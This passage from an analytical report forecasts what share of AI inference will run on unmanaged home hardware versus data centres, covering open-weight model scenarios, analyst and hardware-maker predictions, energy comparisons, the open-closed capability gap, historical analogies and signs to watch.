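In the third scenario, China stops approving most open releases in early 2027 and other countries' laboratories don't replace them. The loss of Alibaba's releases matters most, because 69% of the new fine-tuned and adapted models published in February 2026 were based on its Qwen models, according to Lambert and Brand. Interconnects judged at the start of that year that Qwen's advantage would take at least a year to undo. Home users would still have some alternatives, including Google's Gemma models, which are small enough for local devices and had more than 900 million downloads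 by the summer. The number of machines therefore still grows slightly.

The starting figure for local tokens could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Correcting it would make every share in the table roughly ten times larger or smaller, but the same scenarios would still show a rise, because whether a share rises depends only on the growth rates.

The table leaves out rented servers, which could do more inference than all the home machines together. An unmonitored user who rents enough hardware can also run the best open-weight model, which is much more capable than the best one for a gaming card. If open models stay three to four months behind the frontier, then at the end of 2028 that user would have a model roughly as capable as the frontier models of late summer 2028.

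### What analysts and companies expect

#### Where inference will run

The consulting firm Deloitte predicted that in 2026 almost all AI computing would happen in large data centres or on expensive servers owned by companies, and hardly any on PCs and phones. It reasoned that the AI chips in ordinary devices can handle only quick tasks such as summarising an email, while reasoning models can use more than 100 times as much computing for one answer.

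This prediction seems to have been right. Home computers probably process only about 1% of tokens, and their share of computing must be even lower because they run smaller models. The reasoning behind the prediction is less convincing, since a gaming card can run a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model. Cost and convenience seem to have kept most work in data centres even where home hardware was good enough.

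Deloitte also predicted that inference would make up two-thirds of AI computing in 2026. *Inference drives two-thirds of AI workloads, changing chip deployment* (Knight, 2026) reports the same figure from Positron AI, which sells inference chips. This is weak confirmation because Positron may be repeating a popular estimate, and Deloitte took its figure from an article by Rodrigo Liang, who heads SambaNova, another inference chip maker.

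Deloitte's forecast that companies would spend $400 billion to $450 billion on AI data centres in 2026 looks too low. According to Stewart, Epoch AI projects total capital spending of $770 billion by the largest cloud companies alone, so Deloitte will have underestimated if even 60% of that goes on AI. In February, Epoch AI forecast that these companies would spend $155.1 billion in the first quarter, and they spent $156.1 billion. It expects more than $1 trillion in 2027.

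Other analysts expect a shift away from public clouds. The research firm Futurum forecasts that "hybrid and edge" systems will take 43% of the market for AI platforms by 2030, because companies want more control and prefer to bring models to their data. Even if this is correct, it is weak evidence that unmanaged compute will grow, because hybrid systems still use the public cloud for some work, and a company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how its employees use it.

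*韓 AI 추론 수요 2030년 30배⋯분산형 AI, 2035년 연 500억달러 가치* (안, 2026) reports that the consultancy Access Partnership expects South Korea's demand for inference to grow about 30-fold by 2030. If investment follows its current trend, data centres would fall 86% short of that demand, so the consultancy recommends spreading the work across phones, factories and company servers. But a shortage of that size would also give companies a strong reason to build more data centres. Growth of 30-fold in four years is about 2.3-fold a year, well below the 3.4-fold a year that Epoch AI expects for the world's capacity.

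#### What hardware makers expect

Companies that sell devices are more optimistic about local AI. Mitchell (2026), in *AI's future is being split between device and cloud*, describes AI companies and hardware makers converging on a future where more inference moves to local devices, company premises and private clouds. PC makers have an interest in this because it gives people a reason to replace working computers.

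ABI Research (2025) expected manufacturers to ship 1.3 billion devices with on-device AI in 2025 and 2.3 billion a year by 2030, growth of only about 12% a year. Deloitte, by contrast, puts 2025 sales of PCs and phones with AI chips at "hundreds of millions". The two figures are probably consistent only if ABI counts more kinds of device or simpler chips.

ABI Research's *On-Device Generative AI Expected to Drive Heterogenous AI Chipset Shipments* argued that privacy concerns, delays and network costs would hold back cloud AI. Hosted services have instead grown rapidly so far. In June 2026 ABI still expected strong growth in small AI chips for industrial equipment. But 林 explains in *エッジか、クラウドか？* (2026) that ABI's analysis also covered surging demand for cloud inference and the disruption memory prices were causing in the phone market.

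Even if these forecasts came true, AI chip shipments would mostly measure how many people had replaced a phone or laptop, not how much unmanaged compute existed.

#### Would local inference save energy?

*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) argues that training needs large data centres but inference doesn't. It estimates that moving inference for a billion daily users onto local hardware would save about 19 terawatt-hours a year, or roughly 52 watt-hours per user per day. The paper proposes standards for a new class of personal AI computer, so it advocates this shift.

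Most measurements suggest that shared servers use energy more efficiently than local hardware. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that a data-centre chip delivered 11 to 20 times as much accuracy per unit of energy when serving 64 requests at once as when serving one. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026), which compared how well hosted and local models analyse cause and effect in texts, concludes that shared cloud services use the least energy per token. An organisation with its own graphics processors matches them only if it keeps the hardware more than about 85% busy. Below that level, the study recommends efficient desktop machines such as Macs over dedicated graphics servers.

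Local models can still save energy when they replace a model that is larger than the task needs. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day with 80.2 million questions, in which a program sent each question either to one of four small models on a Mac or to a large model in a data centre. When the program chose correctly 80% of the time, the system used 64% less energy than sending every question to the large model. But most of the saving came from using smaller models, which a data centre could also run. Energy costs therefore give people a reason to use small models, but only a weak reason to run them at home.

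#### The gap between open and closed models

Researchers measure the gap between frontier models and those that run on home hardware more often than they forecast it. In its review of 2025, Epoch AI argued that if current trends held, any frontier ability would soon be very cheap, and a model running on a home graphics card would match it within a year. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, so a model that fits on a gaming card would have to score about 150 by August 2026 to meet that forecast. The 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model had reached 144.9 by February 2026. Later small models may have closed the difference, but the spring scores came too early to show it.

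Interconnects made two predictions for 2026 that can be judged almost in full. It said no other model family could overtake Qwen in overall adoption during the year, which seems to have been correct. It also said the United States "could very well" regain the lead in the smartest open models, but the best open model was still Chinese in early December.

Prediction markets and forecasting sites seem to have no well-defined question about how much inference will run locally. Such a question would be hard to settle because nobody measures the local share today.

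### Will AI follow the personal computer or email?

Saad-Falcon and colleagues compare local AI to the personal computer. From 1946 to 2009, computing per unit of power doubled about every 18 months. Work moved from shared mainframes to PCs once a PC could do what its owner needed, even though mainframes remained more powerful. Local models' accuracy per watt doubled about every ten months between 2023 and 2025. If most people's needs stay modest, local models could take over much everyday work even if they never match the best hosted models.

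The comparison with early PCs suggests that the number of local machines will grow, but it is weaker evidence that their share of inference will. Early PC owners usually had no fast, cheap connection to a shared computer, whereas most laptop owners today can reach a hosted model in seconds. People also need more computing power as agents take on longer tasks. Meanwhile, AI computing power has become more concentrated in large companies. According to Epoch AI, five of them held about 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, compared with a tripling of the world's total in 2025.

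Email developed in the opposite direction. Anyone can run a mail server with free software, and many universities and companies once did, but most people and organisations now use a hosted service such as Gmail. Running a server means filtering spam, installing security updates and getting other servers to accept its messages. A hosting company can spread that work over millions of accounts.

A model on a laptop is much easier to run than a mail server, because it can work offline and does not depend on other servers accepting what it sends. Email is therefore a poor guide to what individuals will do, but a better one for companies, which have to keep a shared model server secure and available all day and already name maintenance as one of the main obstacles to using open models. More people could plausibly run small models for themselves while most organisations rent theirs.

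### Signs to watch

The thresholds below follow from the growth rates in the scenarios, so they depend on the same assumptions.

- Ollama had about 10 million monthly users in November 2026. Fewer than 12 million a year later would favour the scenario where open weights narrow.
- Ollama could publish the number of tokens that its users process locally, leaving out its cloud. If tokens per user tripled in a year, this would favour continued drivers, while growth of less than twofold would favour managed services outgrowing local use.
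- Google's API traffic was nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October 2026. More than 140 billion a year later would favour managed services outgrowing local use, and less than 110 billion would favour continued drivers.
- GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored 158 on Epoch AI's index. If no downloadable model that fits on a gaming card matches that score by the end of 2027, this would favour narrowing.
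- Epoch AI found that the best open models were an average of four months behind closed ones in early 2026. An average of more than eight months would favour narrowing.
- Alibaba has regularly released Qwen models small enough for home computers. Six months without a new one would favour narrowing, and would probably be the earliest sign of it.
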